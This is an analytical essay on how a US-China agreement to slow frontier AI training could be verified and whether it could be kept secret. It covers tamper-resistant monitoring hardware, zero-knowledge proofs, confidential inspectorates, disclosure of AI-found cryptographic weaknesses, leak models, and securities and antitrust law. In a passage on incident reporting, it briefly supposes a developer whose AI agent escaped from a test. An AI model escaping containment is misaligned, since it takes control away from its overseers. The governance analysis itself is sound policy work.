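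### Hardware that neither side has to trust

Whoever builds the monitoring device could rig it. The inspected country might fear that the device was sending out secrets along with the hashes, and the inspecting country might fear that it was ignoring some of the traffic. Both sides could examine the chips, but that would not settle either fear, because no known method can reliably rule out sabotage of a modern chip by a capable state.

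Cankaya and colleagues would instead use an optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. The hashes would travel down an optical fibre, and the splitter would give the operator an exact copy of everything the inspector received. The operator could then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else had been sent. For this channel, the splitter would provide the check that Daley asks for.

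*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) extended the idea to the secure facility. Each country would use processors from its own suppliers, and these processors would repeat the same calculations and compare the answers. The facility would have no connection to the outside and would release only results in a format both countries had approved. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

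False alarms could still undermine the system. When a hash doesn't match, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it checked five million and one in a million failed by accident, inspectors would have five false alarms a day. Each investigation might require the operator to disclose more, so a high error rate would bring back the intrusion that the sealed records were meant to avoid. Cankaya suggests that the two countries test the system for typical errors first and agree in advance how an investigation would proceed.

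Cankaya works at MIRI, but this system seems to conflict with Scher and colleagues' rule that Washington and Beijing receive everything unfiltered. The two are compatible only if information is filtered before it reaches the technical body. If that body receives only hashes and test results, it can pass on everything without revealing any training code. But whatever its staff learned from supervised looks at code would also go to both governments.

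### Confidential computing

Some chips can encrypt the data they are working on and issue a signed statement identifying the software they are running. Manufacturers call this confidential computing, and businesses already use it to protect their data from the companies that run their servers. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view. They also warn of severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers.

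The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a backdoor that let American intelligence read the data or forge the signature. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype for a less hostile setting, in which an AI company investigates how a customer has used its model. The system records each disclosure, and both the customer and the company can read the disclosed text and the reason for it. In a test, the company received exactly the same investigation report that the customer could see, and the report did not repeat the customer's secret. But the AI model decided on its own what to black out, and customers relied on the service to check the AI chips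 for them. The prototype lets the inspected party see what it has disclosed, but a rival state would still want to know who built the service and trained the model.

### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer might publish a sealed version of a model, a set of test sentences and the model's score on them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed model gets that score. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or running it again. By itself, the proof doesn't show how much compute went into training the model.

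Proving something about the training is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a training run lasts a long time, often involves random choices and takes vastly more computation than using the finished model. In ZkAudit, one scheme it covers, the developer seals the training data and the model, and proves that the data produced the model. Auditors can then ask further questions and verify the answers.

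Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run that the developer chose to declare. A company could prove that it had trained one model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP and not declare a larger one, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of its chips.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including proofs of training and chips that count their own calculations, are the least mature. Such chips might take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even the shorter total, five and a half years, is longer than the five-year term that Finke proposes for a whole agreement. Legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could add further delay. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of such mechanisms, leaves these problems out and considers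 only technical feasibility. Cankaya prefers sealed rooms built from existing parts and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup.

| Method | What the rival learns | What might still leak | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The size and timing of workloads | Meters exist but give weak evidence on their own |
| Sealed records with splitters | Whether sampled traffic fits the declared work | Perhaps the volume of traffic, and more if the secure room fails | A design, awaiting a demonstration device |
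| Confidential computing | Which software a chip reports running | Anything the chip's maker or a hacker can extract | In commercial use, but rival states have little reason to trust it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether one stated claim is true | The claim itself, and the number and timing of proofs | Research, not ready for frontier training |

### Proof for a rival and proof for the public

Most of these methods are designed to convince the other government. An American voter could not enter the secure room, choose which records to check or examine the optical splitter. Publishing the hashes would not help much, since a citizen cannot make a Chinese operator produce the matching data. The voter would have to trust the US government's announcement that China had passed.

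That announcement might not be reliable, because both governments could have reasons to overlook a breach. For example, a president might have an election to win, or each side might have something to hide. The inspectors' evidence would then have satisfied the rival government, but the public would not have learned the truth.

Anyone with the right software can check a zero-knowledge proof that a developer has published. A university in Brazil, for example, could do so without permission from the US or Chinese government. But it would still rely on the inspectors to confirm that the sealed model came from the data centre in question and that no other chips were training something else.

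Governments could publish more than a pass or fail. Daley suggests that trusted reviewers keep sensitive methods secret but release their conclusions, including how uncertain they are. An annual report could give the number of records checked, the number that failed and the number that nobody could explain. Telling voters these figures would reveal nothing new to the rival, which would already have them, though a government might still worry about third countries or criminals.

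The inspectors would have to keep secret which records they planned to check next, but they would have less reason to hide their overall chance of catching a cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the arming state holds back because it knows this chance, τ. A government that believed the inspectors would miss almost everything might cheat even if the inspectors were very good at catching cheats.

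## International bodies that can keep secrets

Governments also catch cheats by spying. The United States might learn of an undeclared Chinese data centre from an intercepted phone call, or from an engineer who talks to the CIA. If it published the evidence, other countries could join it in demanding an explanation. But Chinese officials might also work out how it knew, then change their phones or arrest the engineer.

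The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this choice the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma by keeping secrets. Almost half of the organisations in the book's data have some procedure for handling confidential material, although earlier researchers had mostly valued such organisations for spreading information.

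### What it costs to expose a breach

Carnegie and Carson use the term "incrimination benefits" for what a government gains by revealing information that proves a rival has broken the rules or clears the government's own name. "Adaptation costs" are the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour because of what it revealed. For example, after the wars in Yugoslavia began, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders were then able to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

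Publishing photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba won Kennedy a great deal of support, but it had a similar drawback. A CIA memo warned in March 1963 that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Companies have the same problem with their competitors. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipyards' costs, saying that rivals would benefit. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a breach.

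A government could publish its conclusion without saying how it knows. According to Carnegie and Carson, inspectors would then have too little detail to follow up, and other governments might suspect the accuser of manipulating them because it has a stake in the matter.

Suppose the United States would gain 5 by exposing the hidden data centre but lose 8 if it lost its source. Going public would leave it 3 worse off, so it stays silent. Now suppose it can tell an international body in confidence. The body's finding is worth only 4, because some governments will doubt a finding without published evidence. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the details leak, the expected loss is 1.6, and the United States comes out 2.4 ahead. It gains on average as long as the chance of a leak is below 50 per cent.

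The body therefore does not have to be leakproof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states assumed a few countries known for cyber espionage could read some of his organisation's systems. Member states used the systems anyway because they still kept most others out. This is less reassuring for an AI agreement, since the state most likely to steal the information might be the one that the source is watching.

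### From a satellite photograph to a finding

Carnegie and Carson divide the work of a confidential body into three stages. The body receives secret material and stores it safely, its experts compare the material with other evidence, and it publishes a conclusion that leaves out the sensitive details.

In 1992, inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took samples in North Korea suggesting that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs indicated that North Korea was also disguising a nuclear waste site. The United States gave the photographs to the agency, whose director general, Hans Blix, showed them to its board of governors in a closed session in February 1993. The board demanded access to two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the board declared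 it in breach of its obligations.

The photographs alone would have been an American accusation, but the agency could present them alongside its own samples, which gave governments without access to American intelligence a reason to believe the finding. American secrets were only partly protected, because the board has about 35 members and the United States had to accept that all of them would see what its satellites could do.

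Checking also means rejecting bad evidence. In early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts quickly noticed mistakes in them, and on 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. The finding did not restrain the United States, which had already made up its mind and invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

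### The evidence from the nuclear inspectorate

Carnegie and Carson tested their theory on war crimes trials, trade disputes, foreign investment and nuclear weapons. For the nuclear case, they collected data on intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and studied all known cases of countries pursuing nuclear weapons. They compared the periods before and after the agency improved its protection of secrets. The agency made this change in the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. Blix asked governments for intelligence and let only a few of his staff see it.

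After the change, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. This fits the theory, which predicts that governments will disclose more, especially about rivals, when the intelligence they share is better protected, and that potential cheats will then be more cautious.

But the reform coincided with the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson believe made it politically possible. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs in the same period, for reasons that had little to do with how the IAEA stored documents. Carnegie and Carson control for other influences, but it is hard to separate the effects of two changes that happened together at a single agency. The count of suspected facilities also depends on what spies find, and the count of known disclosures leaves out any that are still secret. The finding that governments shared more seems better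 supported than the finding that this reduced the number of facilities.

The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia offers some support from a different field. American officials at first withheld intelligence about Serbian leaders. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, the officials handed over material that helped prosecutors indict one of those leaders, Slobodan Milošević.

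### How two inspectorates handle secrets

Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, the agency may not tell other states what it learns in a country, but it may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it. It can publish summaries about a country's nuclear material if the board and the countries concerned agree. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions, but only member states receive the longer report on how inspections went. Its reports on Iran also go to governments in confidence, though journalists often obtain them within hours.

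The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2022 that, besides those reports, Iranian officials had acquired confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for the inspectors' questions. The IAEA later confirmed that Iran had collected its documents. This is a nearly pure case of a suspect adapting to an investigation, since Iran could read the investigators' notes before answering.

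The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more elaborate rules. Its treaty obliges it to "take every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military facilities. It classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff may see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A separate commission can settle disputes between members about breaches of confidentiality.

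The OPCW shares more information among its members than the IAEA does. Each member can receive the data it needs to be confident that the others are complying, including their routine declarations. The public gets general information about how the treaty is working, and the OPCW can release details about a country if that country consents.

The worst dispute over these rules followed an attack that killed more than forty people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In March 2019, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Then an internal assessment leaked in which one of the agency's engineers argued that someone had more likely placed the gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air, which would have made the Syrian air force a less likely culprit. Russia and Syria used this and later leaks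 to attack the whole investigation.

An OPCW inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules, and the director general said the two had not seen all the evidence. In 2023, another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. That team may well have been right, but in 2019 outsiders had only the published report and a leaked objection to it, so they could not see how the investigators had weighed the engineer's argument against the other evidence. The agency would probably have done better to publish its own summary of the disagreement.

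Carnegie and Carson found that sensitive information rarely leaked from the organisations they studied. Their finding relies partly on interviews with officials, who can only report the leaks they know about. The public did not learn what Iran had taken until many years later.

### Choosing whose breaches to report

A government that shares intelligence with an international body still decides what to share. Carnegie and Carson admit that this gives well-informed states quiet influence, because they will report breaches by their rivals and withhold evidence against their allies. Suppose the United States knows of five breaches by rivals and five by allies. If it reports only the rivals' breaches, the body could investigate each one honestly and still give the false impression that only America's rivals cheat.

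Carnegie and Carson also concede that confidentiality conflicts with the goal of making international organisations more transparent. People outside the organisation cannot examine the evidence behind its findings, and sometimes the accused government can't either. In the 2000s, the United States gave the IAEA documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. The agency questioned Iran about them, but reported in 2008 that it did not have permission to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries. It had reason to say so even if they were genuine, but an innocent government would also have struggled to respond to documents it could not keep and study.

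Carnegie and Carson's main reply is that the organisation can publish its conclusions while protecting its sources. It can also treat a secret document as a tip and look for evidence of its own, which it can then share more freely. When the IAEA set out its case against Iran in November 2011, it said that more than ten member states had supplied information and that their accounts were broadly consistent. This gave readers some idea of how strong the evidence was without identifying any source, though they could not tell whether several of those states had relied on the same spy.

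Selective reporting is harder to fix. An organisation could collect more information itself, but governments rarely give international bodies the power to spy because they fear becoming targets themselves. The organisation would get a fairer picture from several rival intelligence services reporting on each other than from a single service. An AI agreement has some advantage here, because the United States and China can watch each other closely. Smaller members would still have no protection against a breach that suited both countries.

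### When the finding itself is dangerous

In all these cases, the source was more sensitive than the conclusion. The IAEA could announce that North Korea had broken the rules without helping anyone build a bomb. Some discoveries about AI are different because the conclusion itself would help an attacker.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected methods, explain how the attacks worked or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

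*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had kept their discussions of the problem secret since the summer. The first public warning, on 2 December, was confusing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and Bitcoin's price plunged.

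| Question | What the public learned | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the discovery real? | The companies and two governments said it was | Only by trusting them |
| Which methods are weak? | Some in current use, but not the post-quantum standards | Engineers could make informed guesses |
| How serious is it? | Upgrades are urgent, but there is no immediate threat | No |
| When did the companies find it? | "In recent months" | No |
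| What should people do? | Move to post-quantum methods | Largely, as independent cryptographers already advised this |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offered some reassurance. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). But this second opinion came from a close US ally that had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and the centre published no reasoning to support it. Whitehouse referred questions about why the details were secret to the NSA.

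Experts tried to work out what the NSA had left out of its guidance, which did not say that any method had been weakened. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that widely used methods based on 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He believed that RSA, another common method, might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using either method was affected, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Attackers could read the guidance as closely as Valsorda did, so the government could not tell people which methods to replace without also hinting at where to look for weaknesses.

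The public also heard only part of a policy argument. The joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but it did not mention that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, a request VandeHei reported the next day. By 7 December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused their work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA was by then considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI cryptography research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the rules might require researchers to hold security clearances and give the government a first look at findings.

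The technical secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a working method before people could upgrade their systems would have helped criminals and spies. It is much harder to see why the request for a pause had to be secret. Announcing a pause before the warning on 2 December might have hinted at the discovery, but announcing it afterwards would have given attackers almost no new information and would have let legislators and researchers debate whether pausing was wise.

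Anthropic handled a less dangerous finding very differently. On 16 November, it showed new results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, to several outside cryptographers who belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the group's launch later that month. Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best existing attacks to break the current standards. It recommended that people keep moving to those standards.

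In July, Anthropic had also published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* stressed that neither attack affected any system in use. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it ran within hours on a weaker version of the scheme, and anybody with the code could see whether it worked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography engineering blog, points out that subtler attacks are harder to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

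Outsiders could therefore examine the harmless findings, while the ones that mattered most to them remained secret. Anthropic and OpenAI could have reduced this problem by letting a few members of the review group see the December findings and publish a judgement of how serious they were. Every extra reader would have increased the risk of a leak. But the companies had already shared at least some of the information with outsiders, including Cloudflare, and a judgement from cryptographers with no product to sell would have been worth more to the public than another warning from industry.

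### A body for AI reports

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September links the two governments, and neither has announced an independent staff to check the reports. An international body could check them, but it would need different rules for different kinds of reports.

The IAEA's method would work well for a tip about another country's hidden data centre. A few analysts could compare the tip with satellite images, power use and the chip register, and ask for an inspection. If inspectors found the chips, the body could publish that finding without mentioning the tip.

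Confidentiality would do less to make companies report their own accidents. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a state or company has no reason to hand over evidence against itself, however safely the body stores it. American aviation partly addresses this problem by combining confidentiality with leniency. Pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. A developer whose AI agent escaped from a test could get similar leniency for reporting it promptly, though not for breaking a training limit on purpose. Removing names would work less well for AI, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved.

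Findings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to report. If a test by the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft revealed a way to break encryption, the two governments best able to use it could learn the method, because the draft lets Washington and Beijing see everything. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so the US government may have mixed motives about telling people to fix a weakness.

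The body could instead receive only what defenders need: which systems are at risk, how soon they must be replaced and what to replace them with. It would then have to confirm the claim without learning the method. For a complete attack on encryption, its staff could ask the company to decode a test message they had created. That test would not have worked in the December case, because VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they might with enough computing power. The body's experts would have needed to read the mathematics in a secure room and take nothing away.

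A company could also publish a hash of its findings on the day it reported them. If the company later released the document, anyone could confirm that it existed on that date. Anthropic and OpenAI could have done this in December without helping attackers.

The body could publish how many intelligence reports about breaches it received, confirmed and rejected each year, broken down by the country accused, without saying who supplied them. If it had confirmed twelve breaches by American rivals but had never received a report about an American ally, readers would have reason to ask why the reports were so one-sided.

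## Whether a slowdown could be kept hidden

Officials and AI companies kept their talks about weak cryptography quiet from the summer of 2026 until December. Those talks concerned one line of research, while a general slowdown in frontier training would affect far more people and change what the companies sell, buy and tell their investors. The United States and China might still want to keep such a slowdown a deep secret, hiding even its existence.

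### Who would have to know

The leaders, their negotiators and the intelligence analysts watching the other side would have to know about the agreement. So would the chief executives of the AI companies, and probably their directors. An outside trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's chief executive would therefore struggle to keep the decision among a few close allies.

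Researchers would notice that a training run had not started, but their managers could give them a reason other than the agreement. An AI company could say that it needed more time for security, which would often be true. Similarly, the officers who removed the Jupiter missiles in 1963 did not know about the bargain with Moscow. Chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would need to know only that an order had changed.

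But the excuse would only work for a short delay. Nobody would be surprised if a training run started a month late, but after a year the people hired to build the next model would ask questions. If the agreement also banned certain research methods, managers would have to tell the researchers using them to stop.

Checking compliance would involve still more people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well. Neither would help much with a deep secret, because engineers cannot report a breach of a rule they have never heard of, so the two governments would have to rely mostly on their own spies.

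### What outsiders would notice

The most obvious sign of a slowdown would be a lack of new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one company released nothing for two months, people would assume it was having trouble, but if all of them stopped releasing stronger models for most of a year, customers and journalists would look for a common cause.

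Chip orders are also hard to hide. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), so investors would notice a large cut. A business partner can reveal a contract too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the public learned from SpaceX's share filing, not Anthropic's, that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

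But a company could slow its training without cancelling any chip orders, by using the chips to run existing models for customers. The data centre would still draw plenty of power, so steady orders and electricity bills would not prove that training was continuing. A drop in either might only mean that customers were leaving.

Staff changes would be more revealing. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build new models to alignment (making models behave as intended) and related work. Amodei announced the move, but recruiters and former colleagues would probably have noticed it anyway.

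These signs could reveal a slowdown without revealing the agreement behind it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from summer 2026, makes a similar point about the two Anthropic models that the US government ordered suspended that June. To an outsider, a government-ordered suspension looks much like a voluntary pause.

Foreign intelligence agencies could find the cause of a slowdown. Scher and Thiergart think chips are easier to track than secret data centres because so few companies make chips or the equipment to produce them. That helps the parties to an agreement check each other, but it also means a third government with one good source at a chipmaker could learn a lot. If that government resented being left out, it would have a reason to publish what it knew.

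### A model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of leaks to test theories such as a faked moon landing. It assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

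φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years, and Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff might have known about it. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became available, and Grimes counted 6,700 people who might have known. The FBI's flawed forensic testing came out after six years, and he counted 500. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

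Estimates of the leak rate range from about 4 leaks per million people per year, based on PRISM, to about 245, based on the FBI case.

Suppose 5,000 people knew about a secret slowdown, with 500 at each of six companies and 2,000 officials, inspectors and suppliers. At 4 leaks per million people a year, φ is about 0.0198. Over five years, φt is 0.099 and L, the chance of exposure, is 0.094, or about 9 per cent. The table shows how much this chance depends on the leak rate and the number of people.

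| People who know | Chance of a leak in five years, lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 97% |

### Why the 9 per cent is doubtful

A range from 9 to 97 per cent is too wide to be a useful forecast, and there are good reasons to distrust both ends. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He concedes this but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. One of those choices was to assume that 30,000 people knew about PRISM, when probably far fewer did. If only 1,000 did, the same method gives a leak rate 30 times higher, and the chance that a secret shared by 5,000 people is exposed within five years rises from 9 to 90 per cent.

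The Tuskegee case is a strange one to include, because the doctors published papers about the study in medical journals. It shows how long people can ignore something shocking rather than how long it can be kept secret.

The formula has problems too. Since φ can never exceed 1, the model takes about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, even for a secret that everyone on Earth knows. The original version also let the chance of exposure fall as the people in the secret died, which makes no sense because the secret may already be out. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016). The fix doesn't affect the 9 per cent figure, which is for a constant number of people.

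The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders and treats each leak as independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected model, still treats leaks as independent. In practice, one leak can lead to others, as when a reporter hears a rumour from one employee and calls their colleagues.

### Would AI staff leak?

Snowden and the whistleblowers in the other two cases thought their employers were doing something wrong. Many AI employees want the option of a slowdown, as their July 2026 letter showed. They would have less reason to expose one, so their leak rate might be lower than the NSA's.

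There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. The employees asked for a public effort, and some would object to a private deal between executives and officials even if they liked its purpose. Others own shares and would lose money from a slowdown. A supporter might also leak because a rival was cheating and nobody would do anything about it.

AI companies don't have the NSA's habits of secrecy either. Their employees risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued if they talk to a reporter, while NSA employees risk prison. In September 2026, three sources revealed that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Executives talk to reporters too. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters in the summer that he had discussed with White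 House officials the need to slow AI development.

No one has measured how often AI staff leak information, and good data on that would matter more than my reading of these facts.

### What companies must tell investors

A listed company has to tell its investors about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. American law does not require it to publish every such fact immediately, but it must regularly report its results and main risks, and it must not mislead investors with half-truths.

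A company can announce that a document exists and still keep its contents secret. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for its share sale to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The public did not see the filing until 26 October.

Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) pointed out that the company did not say when the delay had happened, which model it affected or whether the release would be late.

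On 30 November, eleven days after the shares were due to start trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This may be the delay mentioned in the filing, in which case investors had known about it for five weeks without knowing the dates.

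A company can therefore disclose a delay while keeping the details vague. Hiding an agreement with rivals would be much riskier. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors would assume this refers to Anthropic's own choices, so it would badly mislead them if the company had secretly promised two governments to stop training larger models.

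In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would do most of the work of pacing frontier development only once the whole industry joined in. A secret ban on research into AI that improves AI would contradict the plan investors had paid for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' financial interests. That gives them more freedom to slow down, but it doesn't let them mislead anyone about it.

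An employee could also make money by exposing the deception. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. The secret would also be worth a great deal to anyone who traded on it, since roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law poses little risk to a company that slows down alone, but companies that slow down together may be breaking it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. They usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output this way, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause closely resembles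 such an agreement.

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a formal pact is much riskier. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

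The companies could argue that they acted for safety. In 1978, engineers used a similar argument to defend a rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, and lost. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but no company's lawyers would want to rely on that, since losing could mean paying three times the damage.

The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause trustworthy are also evidence of an agreement. Companies could reduce the evidence by writing less down, but then they would have less reason to trust each other. The Justice Department also generally does not criminally charge the first cartel member to confess, so each company in a hidden pact would have a reason to confess before the others.

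A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, since Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, but Congress passes statutes in public. Private, informal approval from an official would not be enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not excuse themselves by showing that officials had tacitly approved.

Official guidance offers little help. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The FTC's published questions cover information sharing, among other things, but do not mention a pause in AI development. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce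 was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether AI companies needed clearer guidance.

Beyond guidance, the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Those that involve oversight would be of little use to anyone trying to hide the whole arrangement.

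### A leak compared with an announcement

Announcing a slowdown has drawbacks too. In September 2026, the month Amodei publicly called for one, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Critics will also say that a slowdown protects the leading companies or is too short to matter.

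But a company that announces a slowdown can at least explain it. Amodei could say straight away that no security incident had caused the November delay. If the delay had leaked instead, people would have suspected an incident, and they would have had less reason to believe a denial from a company they had just caught hiding the delay.

A leaked agreement between governments would do wider damage. Investors would sue over misleading filings, and lawyers in competition cases would have documents to support what they had only suspected. Legislators would wonder what else the two governments had promised, as senators did about the SALT I understandings in 1974. Each government might also suspect the other of the leak, and the agreement could collapse even if both had kept to it.

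Suppose a government would lose 3 units of political support from public criticism if it announced a slowdown, and 10 if it kept the slowdown secret and word leaked. Secrecy is then better only if the chance of a leak is below 30 per cent. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance is 9 per cent for 5,000 people over five years, which favours secrecy. The chance reaches 30 per cent at about 15 leaks per million people per year, which is less than four times his lowest rate and far below his highest. To choose secrecy, a government would have to be very sure that its people would not leak, and it would still have to worry about what outsiders could see.

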